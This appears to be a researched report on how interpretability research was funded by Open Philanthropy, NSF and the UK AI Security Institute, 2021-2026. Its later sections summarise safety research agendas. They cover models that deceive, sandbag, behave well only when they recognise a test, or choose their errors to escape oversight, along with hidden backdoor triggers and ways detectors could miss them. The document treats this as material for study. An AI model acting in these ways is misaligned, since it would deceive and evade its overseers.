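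Academics, people in industry and independent researchers could all apply. Applicants had to describe the work and the result they hoped for, and explain how that result would help prevent the failures Open Philanthropy feared or make it less likely that humanity would lose its influence over the future to power-seeking AI. Open Philanthropy advised them to spend most of the proposal on the research, but said it would examine their argument about risk critically.

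Open Philanthropy asked much less of grant recipients than DARPA had, requiring only a three-page report every six months and a final report. It would not renew grants, but it might invite the best recipients to apply for larger and longer ones. The draft application form applied the usual 10% cap on universities' indirect costs and encouraged bigger computing budgets than academics normally request. Open Philanthropy was also willing to pay OpenAI for access to its larger models, but that access was little use for reverse-engineering circuits because it did not include the weights.

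### Who received the money

The published total for the awards, which are dated April 2022, has risen twice. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* originally gave $14,459,002. Open Philanthropy had raised the figure to $15,700,072 by March 2024, and it rose again in May 2025, to the $16,604,737 given in Good Ventures' publication of the same title. All three figures describe the same funding. Open Philanthropy recommended the grants and Good Ventures was its main funder, so adding the two organisations' figures together counts the same dollars twice.

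| Version | Total for all four directions | Interpretability recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | $14,459,002 | David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Roger Grosse, Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang |
| March 2024 | $15,700,072 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Grosse, Surya Ganguli |
| May 2025 | $16,604,737 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Grosse, Ganguli, Yonatan Belinkov |

The university recipients were Bau at Northeastern, Belilovsky at Concordia, Fong at Princeton, Grosse at Toronto, Ganguli at Stanford and Belinkov at the Technion in Israel. MacDiarmid and Wang were listed without an institution. In 2024 Open Philanthropy removed them from the published list, along with the two recipients in other research directions who had no institution listed. The total rose at the same time, so the list probably got shorter because the format changed, not because anyone lost a grant.

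New recipients may explain the increases. The first increase, of $1,241,070, came when three names were added to the list of recipients, including Ganguli's. The second, of $904,665, came when only Belinkov's was added, and would fit under the $1 million limit for a single grant. But Belinkov had already credited an Open Philanthropy alignment grant in a 2022 paper, so the date a name was added doesn't reliably show when the funding began.

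Open Philanthropy did not publish a figure for interpretability alone. The original list had 24 recipients, which gives an average grant of about $602,000 if the list was complete. Six grants of that size would total $3.6 million, and six at the normal limit of $1 million would total $6 million. Either way, most of the call's money went to other directions, particularly human feedback and truthful AI.

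### What Bau's and Belinkov's groups produced

Bau, whose Network Dissection had used NSF and navy money, was now studying how language models store facts, one of the questions Olah had listed. In February 2022, two months before the awards, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) described a way to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle.

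The method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The researchers give it a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations as it predicts "Seattle". Next they add random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong. Finally they keep the noise but restore one activation from the clean run. The importance of that activation is its indirect effect:

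IE = P(correct answer with noise and one activation restored) − P(correct answer with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in the fifteenth layer, at the last word of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, almost half. Most of that effect passed through the layer's feed-forward module, which processes each word separately. The attention module, which moves information between words, mattered more at the end of the prompt.

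To test this account, Meng and colleagues tried to change a fact by editing one matrix of weights. They treated the matrix W as a lookup table that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value v, representing what the model knows about it. To attach a new value v\* to the key k\* they used

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces, which helps the edit avoid changing other facts. Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the table now returns the new fact.

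The group inserted false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After an edit, GPT-2 XL rated the false answer as more likely than the true one essentially every time, and 96.4% of the time when the group rephrased the prompt. For related subjects that should not have changed, it still rated the true answer as more likely 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the statement every time, but it reduced accuracy on related subjects to 40.4%. Fifteen volunteers found text from the edited model more consistent with the inserted statement than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

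This is good evidence that the middle layers can hold such facts, but weaker evidence about how the model normally retrieves them, because a change in one place can alter an answer even if the model usually works it out using several others. The edits also worked in only one direction. Teaching the model that a landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle does not teach it that the Space Needle is a landmark in Seattle.

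The published paper acknowledges an Open Philanthropy alignment grant to Meng, Bau and Belinkov, and the DARPA explainable-AI contract that the journal version of Network Dissection also acknowledges. The first version came out before April 2022, so Open Philanthropy cannot have prompted the project, but it helped pay for the later work.

The alignment grant had a clearer role in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which Bau, Belinkov and colleagues released in October 2022. They credited the whole project to the grant in the acknowledgements. The earlier method broke down after a few dozen edits, but the new one calculated many edits together and spread them over several layers. After 10,000 false facts were inserted, GPT-J gave the inserted answer a higher probability than the true one 98.9% of the time, and 88.6% of the time when prompts were rephrased. The edits also reduced accuracy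 on related facts from 83.5% to 73.7%. The group used workstations with one 48-gigabyte graphics card for GPT-J and two for the larger GPT-NeoX, which a grant of this size could easily cover.

Bau's group took up Olah's question about meta-learning. If a prompt contains a few pairs such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", a language model will usually continue with the opposite of the next word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Eric Todd, Bau and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads carries a compact representation of the demonstrated task. They extracted this "function vector" and added it to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples.

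Adding the vector raised GPT-J's average score over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the much larger Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. The group tested only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector captures. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When the researchers added the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "When I think of x, I usually" with the opposite of x in 61.1% of cases, up from 0%.

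The group could add and subtract some vectors to make new ones. They took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first item, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector should make the model name the capital of the last item, so a list ending in "France" should give "Paris". It worked 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was given ten examples. For antonyms, the same method worked only 7% of the time, compared with 25% with examples. The researchers said they had not fully explained how models learn from a prompt, and the result does not settle whether mesa-optimisation is involved.

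Open Philanthropy supported four of the six people who wrote this paper, and an NSF grant supported three, including one who also had Open Philanthropy support. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided computing. By then Open Philanthropy had also given Northeastern a further $562,128 for Bau's work on language models, so the paper's credit to Open Philanthropy could refer to either grant.

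These projects answered questions Olah had asked, but they did not quite use the kind of method he had asked for. Researchers using causal tracing start from a fact they already have in mind, and those using function vectors start from a task they have chosen. Neither method would reveal an algorithm that nobody expected, and finding such algorithms was the reason for reading a network like code.

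Belinkov's group came closer to the language of the call with its research on circuits in language models. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), on how to find a circuit that accounts for a model's behaviour, acknowledges the alignment grant. So does *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), which also acknowledges a separate Open Philanthropy grant to Bau. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), on carrying circuit information from one language model to another, credits Coefficient Giving, the funder's new name. The 2025 and 2026 papers also acknowledge the same European Research Council award, and all three acknowledge Israeli public funding, so philanthropy provided only part of the money.

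### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund was a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Nick Beckstead, who had run the 2021 call with Bergal, worked there when FTX collapsed in November 2022. On 10 November, he announced the team's resignation in *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* (Beckstead, 2022). The team expected that the fund would be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed (Fortune, 2022).

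The April 2022 interpretability awards did not depend on FTX, and their published total rose in the years after FTX collapsed. The collapse probably harmed university interpretability research indirectly. Professors seeking private money for it had one fewer place to apply, so Open Philanthropy became more important to them.

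## National Science Foundation safety awards and a shared research platform, 2023–2024

In February 2023, NSF opened a $20 million programme on AI safety with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. NSF had funded interpretability before, but mostly through awards for other subjects, such as computer vision. The agency told applicants to the new programme that safety might depend on looking inside a model, but the eleven projects it funded were on other topics. It made a larger contribution to interpretability in May 2024, when it awarded Northeastern University $9 million to build a platform for experiments on models too large for most university laboratories to run.

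### How private money entered a federal programme

NSF called its 2023 programme Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, where "learning-enabled" describes any system with a machine-learning component, such as a chatbot or a self-driving car. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF offered $10 million in each of two fiscal years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to research projects. If all of it counted towards the $20 million, philanthropy paid for a quarter of the programme.

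Open Philanthropy gave up control over who received the money. NSF reviewed the proposals, usually with three to ten outside experts for each, and chose the recipients. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe the process and read the proposals, the reviews without the reviewers' names, and later the grantees' annual and final reports. NSF also barred employees of both organizations from taking part in any proposal, even unpaid.

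The partnership also reduced the share of the money that reached research. NSF set no special limit on indirect costs, so universities could charge their negotiated federal rates. Under Open Philanthropy's usual 10% cap, $5 million would leave about $4.5 million for research. At a 55% rate, with the exemptions in the sample budget described earlier, it would leave about $3.5 million. But the partnership probably helped Open Philanthropy reach engineers who had never heard of the Alignment Forum and universities that would have refused a 10% rate.

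### What applicants had to promise

NSF offered two sizes of grant: up to $800,000 for up to three years, or between $800,001 and $1.5 million for up to four. Proposals could run to 15 pages, three times Open Philanthropy's limit in 2021. NSF returned any proposal without review if it lacked one of four labelled sections:

- **Components:** which parts of the system learn, and why they suit it.
- **Rationale:** what safety means for the whole system, in plain language but precise enough to prove or measure, and why it is critical.
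- **Safety plan:** the conditions under which the system should be safe, and a technique for establishing how far it is.
- **Validation:** how the team would test that technique, through simulation, prototypes and real systems. The larger projects had to experiment on an actual learning-enabled system.

NSF excluded work that made systems safer only by making them more accurate on standard tasks. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers.

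NSF's argument that testing is not enough was close to Olah's. It told applicants that checking a model against a fixed set of tests gives limited assurance in unprecedented conditions, and that systems must withstand "unknown unknowns". It added that black-box testing would miss some unexpected behaviour, so safety might in some instances depend on "inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" and on reverse-engineering them. NSF also mentioned improving systems by directly changing their internal logic, which is roughly what Meng and Bau had done when they edited facts in GPT-2 XL. Its list of undesirable behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", a mild version of the fear behind the 2021 call, but NSF did not mention AI systems seeking power over people.

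Open Philanthropy's call emphasized interpretability much more than NSF's did. Open Philanthropy had made it one of four research directions and published a long guide to it. NSF mentioned it in one sentence, and did not include it in the requirements for every proposal or in the examples of what safety could mean. Those examples were robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare events, safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings, and reliability when people make mistakes.

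The required sections were probably a bigger obstacle. An engineer who wants a drone to stay within two metres of its planned path in any wind up to a certain strength can state that property, prove it from a model of the drone, and test it in a wind tunnel. A researcher who wants to know how a language model represents truth has no such property to state, and one looking for behaviour that nobody anticipated cannot specify it in the proposal. Olah had said that a rigorous account of something narrow was valuable, but NSF wanted applicants to reason about the safety of a whole system.

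An interpretability group could still have written a fundable proposal, for example by using a probe to flag unsafe outputs and measuring how often it missed them. But this would have been a monitoring project, and a group that wanted to study circuits for their own sake had little reason to apply.

### Eleven projects and a count

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October 2023, giving $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. The table groups the projects by subject, based on the short descriptions NSF published with the announcement. For projects shared by several universities, it lists only the first one named.

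| Subject | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power systems and reinforcement learning | 8 | Princeton, Virginia Tech, Michigan, Pennsylvania (two), Illinois, Virginia, Nebraska-Lincoln |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard, UCLA |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin-Madison |
| Interpretability | 0 | None |

The Virginia project is typical of the largest group. Its team planned to stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic situations, find the ones that made it fail, and improve the software to prevent the same failures. According to GRASP Lab's *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the team on one of the two Pennsylvania projects first designs a system that is provably robust to foreseeable uncertainties, then automatically monitors its safety in use. Neither approach requires knowing what the network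 has learned.

The two generative AI projects were closer to the concerns of the 2021 call. The Harvard team set out to develop ways of deploying AI with mathematical assurances that it would behave as intended. The UCLA and Illinois team planned algorithms to check and enforce safety constraints on AI systems that generate sequences, such as text. Either team might examine activations, which a description of a few sentences could easily omit, so the count of zero refers only to projects with interpretability as a stated aim.

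Individual examples suggest that NSF's later awards follow the same pattern. One, which began in October 2024, gave a Georgia Tech professor $400,000, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. The abstract in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* proposes tools from control theory and formal methods and does not mention interpretability. Another project, whose abstract on the grants site GrantEngine acknowledges the partnership with Open Philanthropy, tests its methods on small autonomous vehicles.

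The closest to an exception is a project on self-driving cars, led by Xi Peng and described in Deep-REAL's *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*. Peng's team trains models to be right for valid reasons, and has built a tool that predicts an image model's failures from how strongly the model responds to concepts people can name. This is interpretability in the broad sense, closer to DARPA's explainable AI than to reverse-engineering. The project's title resembles the programme's name, but its page lists no funder, so it may not be part of the programme.

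The awards alone don't show whether reviewers rejected interpretability proposals or received few. Either way, $5 million from Open Philanthropy, the field's main philanthropic funder, seems to have paid for very little interpretability research. That is not necessarily a failure, since Open Philanthropy said the grant was for finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems, and the chosen projects fit that purpose well. But a funder that wants academics to study the inner workings of models has to do more than mention the topic in its call for proposals.

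### Why one university could not do it alone

The obstacle for many interpretability groups was the size of the models. A parameter stored at the usual 16-bit precision takes two bytes, so GPT-J, with six billion parameters, needs about 12 gigabytes and fits on the single 48-gigabyte GPU that Bau's group used to edit it. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and needs about 810 gigabytes for its weights alone. Holding them takes eleven of the 80-gigabyte GPUs found in well-equipped laboratories.

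In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues looked for signs of this obstacle in the models researchers studied. They took 184 papers from an existing survey of interpretability research and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. They compared those models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open models had become available.

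Hardware is only one possible explanation for the gap. Small models are also easier to take apart, and in 2021 Christiano advised researchers to stop worrying about scale until they could understand small pieces well. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggested only that engineering and infrastructure "may" account for part of the gap, and they had an interest in the answer because they were building a platform to close it. Still, researchers can't use small models to study abilities that appear only in large ones.

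Researchers needed more than money for processors. Arjun Guha, one of the professors leading the project, explained in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence* that scientists need to run models very differently from companies. Companies' software is built to return answers quickly and hides the intermediate calculations. To get those calculations from a very large model, a laboratory must split the model across many processors and adapt its own code to work with the pieces.

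Universities normally lend out whole machines on their supercomputers, so a researcher whose experiment takes one second must still reserve the processors and load hundreds of gigabytes of model weights. The next researcher then repeats these steps for the same model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is designed to avoid this repetition by loading a model once and letting many people use it. "Inference" here means running a trained model to get an output.

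### Running an experiment on a model hosted elsewhere

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the process with an experiment on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A researcher gives the model the prompt "The truth is the" to find out what happens if three particular neurons become very active.

1. The researcher installs NNsight, a free library that extends PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, and creates an NDIF account.
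2. On a laptop, the researcher writes a few lines of code that name the model, give the prompt, set the three neurons to 10 at the last word, and mark the model's output for saving. The model does not run yet.
3. NNsight turns the code into an "intervention graph", a record of every operation in the experiment and the points where it connects to the model.
4. The researcher adds the instruction `remote=True`, and NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. It does not send any part of the model.
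5. If the model is spread over several processors, NDIF passes the whole graph to each of them. They run the model on the prompt, and carry out the researcher's operations at the chosen points.
6. NDIF collects the results, and the laptop downloads only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In this example, the change reverses the model's meaning, so that it produces a word like "lie" where it would have produced "truth".

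The intervention graph is what makes sharing possible, because it separates the experiment from the machinery that runs the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a model as a set of values V and a set of operations A that turn some values into others. The experiment adds its own values V′ and operations A′. Two kinds of connection join them:

getters ⊆ V × A′, and setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter passes a value from the model to the researcher's operations, and a setter passes one of the researcher's values back into the model. These connections must not form a loop. For instance, in a single run a researcher can use an activation from layer 10 to change layer 30, but not the reverse, because layer 30 already depends on layer 10.

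Most of the methods that Bau's group had used fit this form. In causal tracing, a getter copies an activation from the clean run, and a setter writes it into the run with noise. Probing needs only getters. Researchers can also compute gradients, edit weights or train small extra networks. They can test their code locally on a small model before sending it to a large one. People who do not program can use Workbench, a version that runs in a web browser.

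NDIF works only with models whose owners have released the weights. It widens academics' access to the best open models, but they cannot use it to study the internals of ChatGPT or Gemini, the systems that most people use.

### NSF's reason, and the money so far

NSF justified the award mainly by the need for scientific understanding and academic access. The agency pointed out that models often have more than 100 billion parameters and that academics had no platform for examining their internal computations. Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that chatbots had changed society's relationship with AI although nobody fully understood how they worked. The programme director, Eleni Miltsakaki, also cited safety, saying that NDIF would help researchers explore what makes language models safe and secure, and linked this to the White House's executive order on AI.

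NDIF's users were much freer to choose their topics than applicants to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had been. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the NSF-funded machines are for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. NDIF lists no requirement that their work bear on safety, so they can use the platform to reverse-engineer how a model does arithmetic as well as to detect deception.

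NSF made the award as a cooperative agreement that runs from May 2024 to April 2028. It first formally committed $1,609,400. By August 2025 it had raised this to $6,191,643, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. That was 69% of the announced $9 million, about a third of the way through the agreement. The remaining $2.8 million was not yet guaranteed. The award covers the computing service, the software library, and a national training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

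### What NDIF had become by 2026

In mid-2026, NDIF was free for researchers to use. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 processors and six machines with four older A40s each, for a total of 32 processors, which is modest for a national service. The eight H200s have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold Llama 3.1 405B but not to hold it and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 at the same time. NDIF listed both models as "warm" and two smaller Llama models as "hot", so researchers presumably had to wait for the two large models to load.

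NDIF reported more than 110 published papers that used its tools and more than 1,200 members in its online community. On an earlier version of its site, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF claimed more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. These numbers are hard to interpret as a return on NSF's money because they combine the hosted service with NNsight, which anyone can run on their own machines. A paper that used NNsight on a small model counts, even though it didn't need a national platform. The number of experiments on the large hosted models would be more informative.

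NSF still described the platform in the future tense in 2026, writing in *NAIRR at 2 years* that NDIF "will provide" insights into how language models process information. NDIF draws on NAIRR, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing from government and companies. NSF also named the DeltaAI supercomputer in Illinois as NDIF's host, as in the original plan, but NDIF says it runs on Delta, a related machine there.

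NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026. NSF is instead making it permanent, and announced an operations centre for it in September 2026, as GovExec (2026) reported. NAIRR could give NDIF a source of computing after NDIF's own agreement ends in 2028. But it might not pay the engineers who keep NDIF running, and interpretability researchers have to share it with more than 600 research teams working on subjects from crop pests to cancer treatment.

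In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (March 2025), Bau, McGrath and colleagues urged the White House to provide sustained funding for NDIF and other interpretability research. They also proposed that companies with closed models could keep the weights secret but let outsiders send experiments to the models, as researchers already do with NDIF. The companies could monitor the experiments and limit how much data left their machines.

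Access to the activations of companies' models would give academics far more than the text that companies now sell them. But an outsider who saved enough activations might be able to reconstruct valuable parts of a model, so the limit on downloads would be very important. Companies would also have to provide this access voluntarily or be required to, and NSF's award could not make either happen.

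### One laboratory, two funders

The platform came from a laboratory that already had philanthropic funding. After the April 2022 award from the alignment call, Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern three more grants for work in Bau's group.

| Date | Funder | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $562,128 over two years | Bau's research on interpreting large language models |
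| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $116,072 | A postdoc position for Sam Marks, to work on mechanistic interpretability |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $1,095,017 over two years | Bau's research on interpreting large language models |
| May 2024 | NSF | $9 million over four years, with $6,191,643 committed by August 2025 | NDIF's computing, software and training |

The three Open Philanthropy grants total $1,773,217, about a fifth of NSF's award. The 2024 grant was almost twice as large as the 2022 grant and covered the same length of time, so Open Philanthropy was expanding its support as the federal money arrived. If the 2024 grant's two-year term began that year, it ran out during 2026, two years before NSF's.

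The smallest award is the easiest to interpret because Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* names the researcher, the professor and the branch of the field. If overhead is 10% of direct costs, about $105,500 would be left, probably enough to employ a postdoc for little more than a year. A grant like this can bring a particular researcher into a field quickly. NSF's peer review is poorly suited to that because the agency aims to answer applicants within six months and evaluates the project more than the person to be hired.

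The descriptions of the two larger grants give almost nothing beyond the research subject, so Bau evidently had wide freedom within it. NSF specified what Northeastern would build but left the experiments to the users. The two kinds of support complement each other because a laboratory needs both people with time to think of experiments and a machine to run them on.

The funders gave different reasons for supporting similar research. Open Philanthropy classified its grants under potential risks from advanced AI. NSF described its goals as understanding a new technology and opening it to more scientists. By March 2025, Bau was presenting the same platform to a new administration as a route to American dominance in AI. All three arguments depend on knowing what happens inside a model, so a professor can make them all honestly.

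The early philanthropic money also seems to have helped Northeastern win the federal award. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* lists six related publications from Bau's laboratory. At least three of them, the two on editing facts and the one on function vectors, acknowledge Open Philanthropy. Marks, the postdoc whose position Open Philanthropy had funded, was one of the 20 authors of the paper that introduced NNsight and NDIF. The paper appeared in July 2024, only two months after NSF's agreement began, which suggests that much of the software must have existed before the federal money arrived.

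## British, Canadian and European public grants, 2024–2026

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, to test advanced AI models. The institute also began giving grants, opening three schemes in less than a year. The first did not cover interpretability. The latest and largest, the Alignment Project, which Canada helped to back, included it as one of many research areas, alongside complexity theory and economics. The European Research Council (ERC), by contrast, lets researchers choose their own subjects and does not require a safety argument.

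| Scheme | Opened | Budget | Size of award | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Autumn 2024 | £4m first phase, of a planned £8.5m | Up to £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5m | £50,000–£200,000 | Room for 25 to 100 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15m, later £27m | £50,000–£1m | 60 |
| ERC Starting Grants, 2024 round | Yearly | €780m | About €1.6m on average | 494 |

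### Grants for society and grants for security

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) designed its earliest grants to study the systems and infrastructure in which AI models operate. Its *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) argued that the risks of AI depend on this context, and promised about 20 exploratory awards. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the first phase at £4 million, enough for 20 grants at the £200,000 limit.

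Outside reviewers cut a field of more than 300 applicants to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) made the final choice. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists winning projects on AI in judicial decisions, the privacy risks of smart wearables and the collusion of AI agents in games. No project title mentions interpretability. In *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, AISI had asked for work on risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models", though an interpretability group could have argued that a hospital needs to know how a diagnostic model reaches its answers.

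The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the AI Security Institute (AISI) changed its name, and had more room for interpretability. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* includes probes as a possible part of AI control, meaning safety measures designed to hold even if the AI system tries to get round them. AISI also wanted "formalisations of interpretability" and listed a problem it called interpretability for worst-case guarantees.

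For example, a training guarantee that a model errs in at most 0.1% of its actions allows 1,000 errors in a million actions. If ten of those actions would let the model escape oversight, random errors would affect an average of 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 of them, so disaster is unlikely. But a model that could choose its errors could misuse all ten without exceeding the limit. Researchers would have to show that the errors have no hidden structure, which a heat map or a labelled neuron would not do.

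The Challenge Fund's terms were tighter than Open Philanthropy's. Academics and nonprofits anywhere could apply, but they had to propose research that would not happen without the grant. Shortlisted applicants then revised their proposals with a "research sponsor" from the staff of the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI at first planned to pay only when a project finished. After three months, having received more than a hundred applications and some complaints, it switched to monthly payments in arrears, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. A university still had to pay a new postdoc before receiving the grant money, though AISI's *Grants* allowed one advance payment in exceptional cases. The published terms do not name the winners, so they don't show whether any interpretability group received a grant.

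### The Alignment Project's money and partners

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its original partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and two British public funders. Transformer reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that the project covered alignment, control and interpretability.

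The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, which it announced in early 2026 in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three private funders had joined, and total funding had reached £27 million. That averages £450,000 a project, more than twice the maximum under either earlier scheme. Grantees could also receive cloud computing and credits for using companies' models.

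OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It said the money would increase the number of funded teams without influencing which ones AISI chose, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. AISI ran the selection, with outside reviewers and a moderation board. The funding could still influence research more subtly, since a professor who hopes for later grants may hesitate to publish awkward findings about a backer's models. Academics who take money directly from a company have the same problem, with fewer intermediaries.

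As late as March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) promised on its website to hold another grant round that summer. By August, it had updated its web page *The Alignment Project* to say that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Detecting lies in models that do not exist yet

The interpretability section of AISI's research agenda for applicants describes four problems, of which lie detection is closest to Olah's questions of 2021. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones is a poor lie detector, because lying is different from saying something false. A chatbot that plays a thief in a story may say "I never touched the money" without deceiving anyone. A coding assistant may say "I ran the tests", which is true, and leave out that they failed. AISI therefore asked whether researchers can separate an intention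 to deceive from a model's beliefs about what is true. A related worry was that a probe may have found what the model thinks the user believes, which often matches the model's own beliefs.

AISI also asked whether there is a mechanism that every model must use to deceive. If so, a detector could look for it in future models. But if models deceive in different ways, a detector built for today's models may fail on later ones without anyone noticing.

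Training could also weaken a detector, as Christiano had feared in 2021. AISI pointed out that this might happen by accident. If a company deletes every conversation in which its detector finds a lie and trains the next model on the rest, the only lies left for that model to learn from are the ones the detector missed. One suggestion was to combine probes with interrogation. An investigator would ask the model about a particular claim, to establish what the possible lie is about, and use the probe to look for signs of deception that a convincing answer would hide.

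The second problem was that the methods might not work on future models. Researchers usually name an SAE feature by looking at the words that activate it, and AISI doubted this would work if models reasoned in internal numbers instead of words.

Future models may also use concepts that people lack. AISI suggested studying this in superhuman chess programs, which already detect patterns that the best players miss. It also wanted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that need less compute and avoid the "holes" that current ones can have. An SAE is trained to use few features at a time, so a feature for words beginning with S might fail to activate on "snake" if the feature for snakes can carry the same information. An auditor who relied on the S feature would miss that word, and one who relied on a feature for dangerous requests could miss some of those requests in the same way.

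Another part of the agenda concerned model steering, which AISI said nobody had yet turned into a reliable, central technique. It wanted to use steering on models that behave well only because they recognise a test, and on models that deliberately underperform. An alternative was to change the prompt and leave the model alone. If a(x) measures how strongly a prompt x activates the model's representation of being tested, researchers would look for

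x′ that minimises a(x′), where x′ asks the same question as x

The model would then run normally on a question that looks less like a test. This avoids the damage steering can do to a model's other abilities, but a(x) must measure the right thing. If it measures how formal the prompt is, researchers will produce informal test questions and learn very little.

The last problem, "eliciting bad contexts", is to use information inside a model to find an input that would make it behave maliciously. This problem comes closest to Olah's concern with failures nobody thought to test for. But AISI generally starts from a suspected fault, such as lying or test awareness, and looks for it inside the model.

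### Why AISI wanted complexity theorists

AISI arranged *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* by academic discipline so that researchers could go straight to their own field. According to its introduction, AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. This was also a practical way to recruit, because a mathematician who has never trained a neural network can work on a well-defined theorem.

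Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem needs. It matters for AI safety because people, or weaker AI systems, will have to supervise systems that can do things they cannot. In debate, a proposed method of supervision, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges between them. Theorists can try to prove when honesty is the winning strategy and when a dishonest debater can produce arguments too complicated to refute. Such a proof holds even for systems that nobody has built, which experiments on current models cannot guarantee. Two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, supported it because it pursues provable guarantees.

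Complexity theory may also help with partial interpretability. The AI Security Institute expected that researchers might one day understand the top level of a model without understanding the parts beneath, and its *Computational Complexity Theory* proposes treating this as a small circuit that calls opaque functions. Suppose an AI agent decides whether to run a program by combining three judgements: the code looks useful, the user has permission, and nobody is watching. Even if researchers did not know how the model makes any of these judgements, they would learn something alarming from how it combines them.

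This picture could change what theorists know about backdoors, the hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Existing results show that backdoors can be extremely hard to detect. Most encryption techniques, which could hide a trigger, need large circuits, so AISI asked whether those results would still hold if the top-level circuit had to be small. If they do not hold, an auditor might be able to find triggers that are undetectable in general. However, an attacker might hide the encryption inside one of the opaque functions.

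The proofs also rest on strong assumptions. AISI acknowledged that its preferred version of debate requires one participant to use an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially, and the honest side to estimate probabilities accurately. Such a theorem shows what is possible in principle, but someone still has to build a system that meets its conditions.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) funded learning theory for a different reason. Infinitely many functions can fit the same training data and give different answers elsewhere, so the training method and the network's design influence which one a model learns. AISI's *Learning Theory* argues that because frontier models "are not easily interpretable in deployment", the most practical way to prevent harmful behaviour in new situations is to understand and steer these influences. AISI was, in effect, funding an alternative in case interpretability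 proved inadequate. It also asked whether someone could reconstruct a model's hidden goal from records of its training, which would help an auditor who could not interpret the finished network.

### The projects that won

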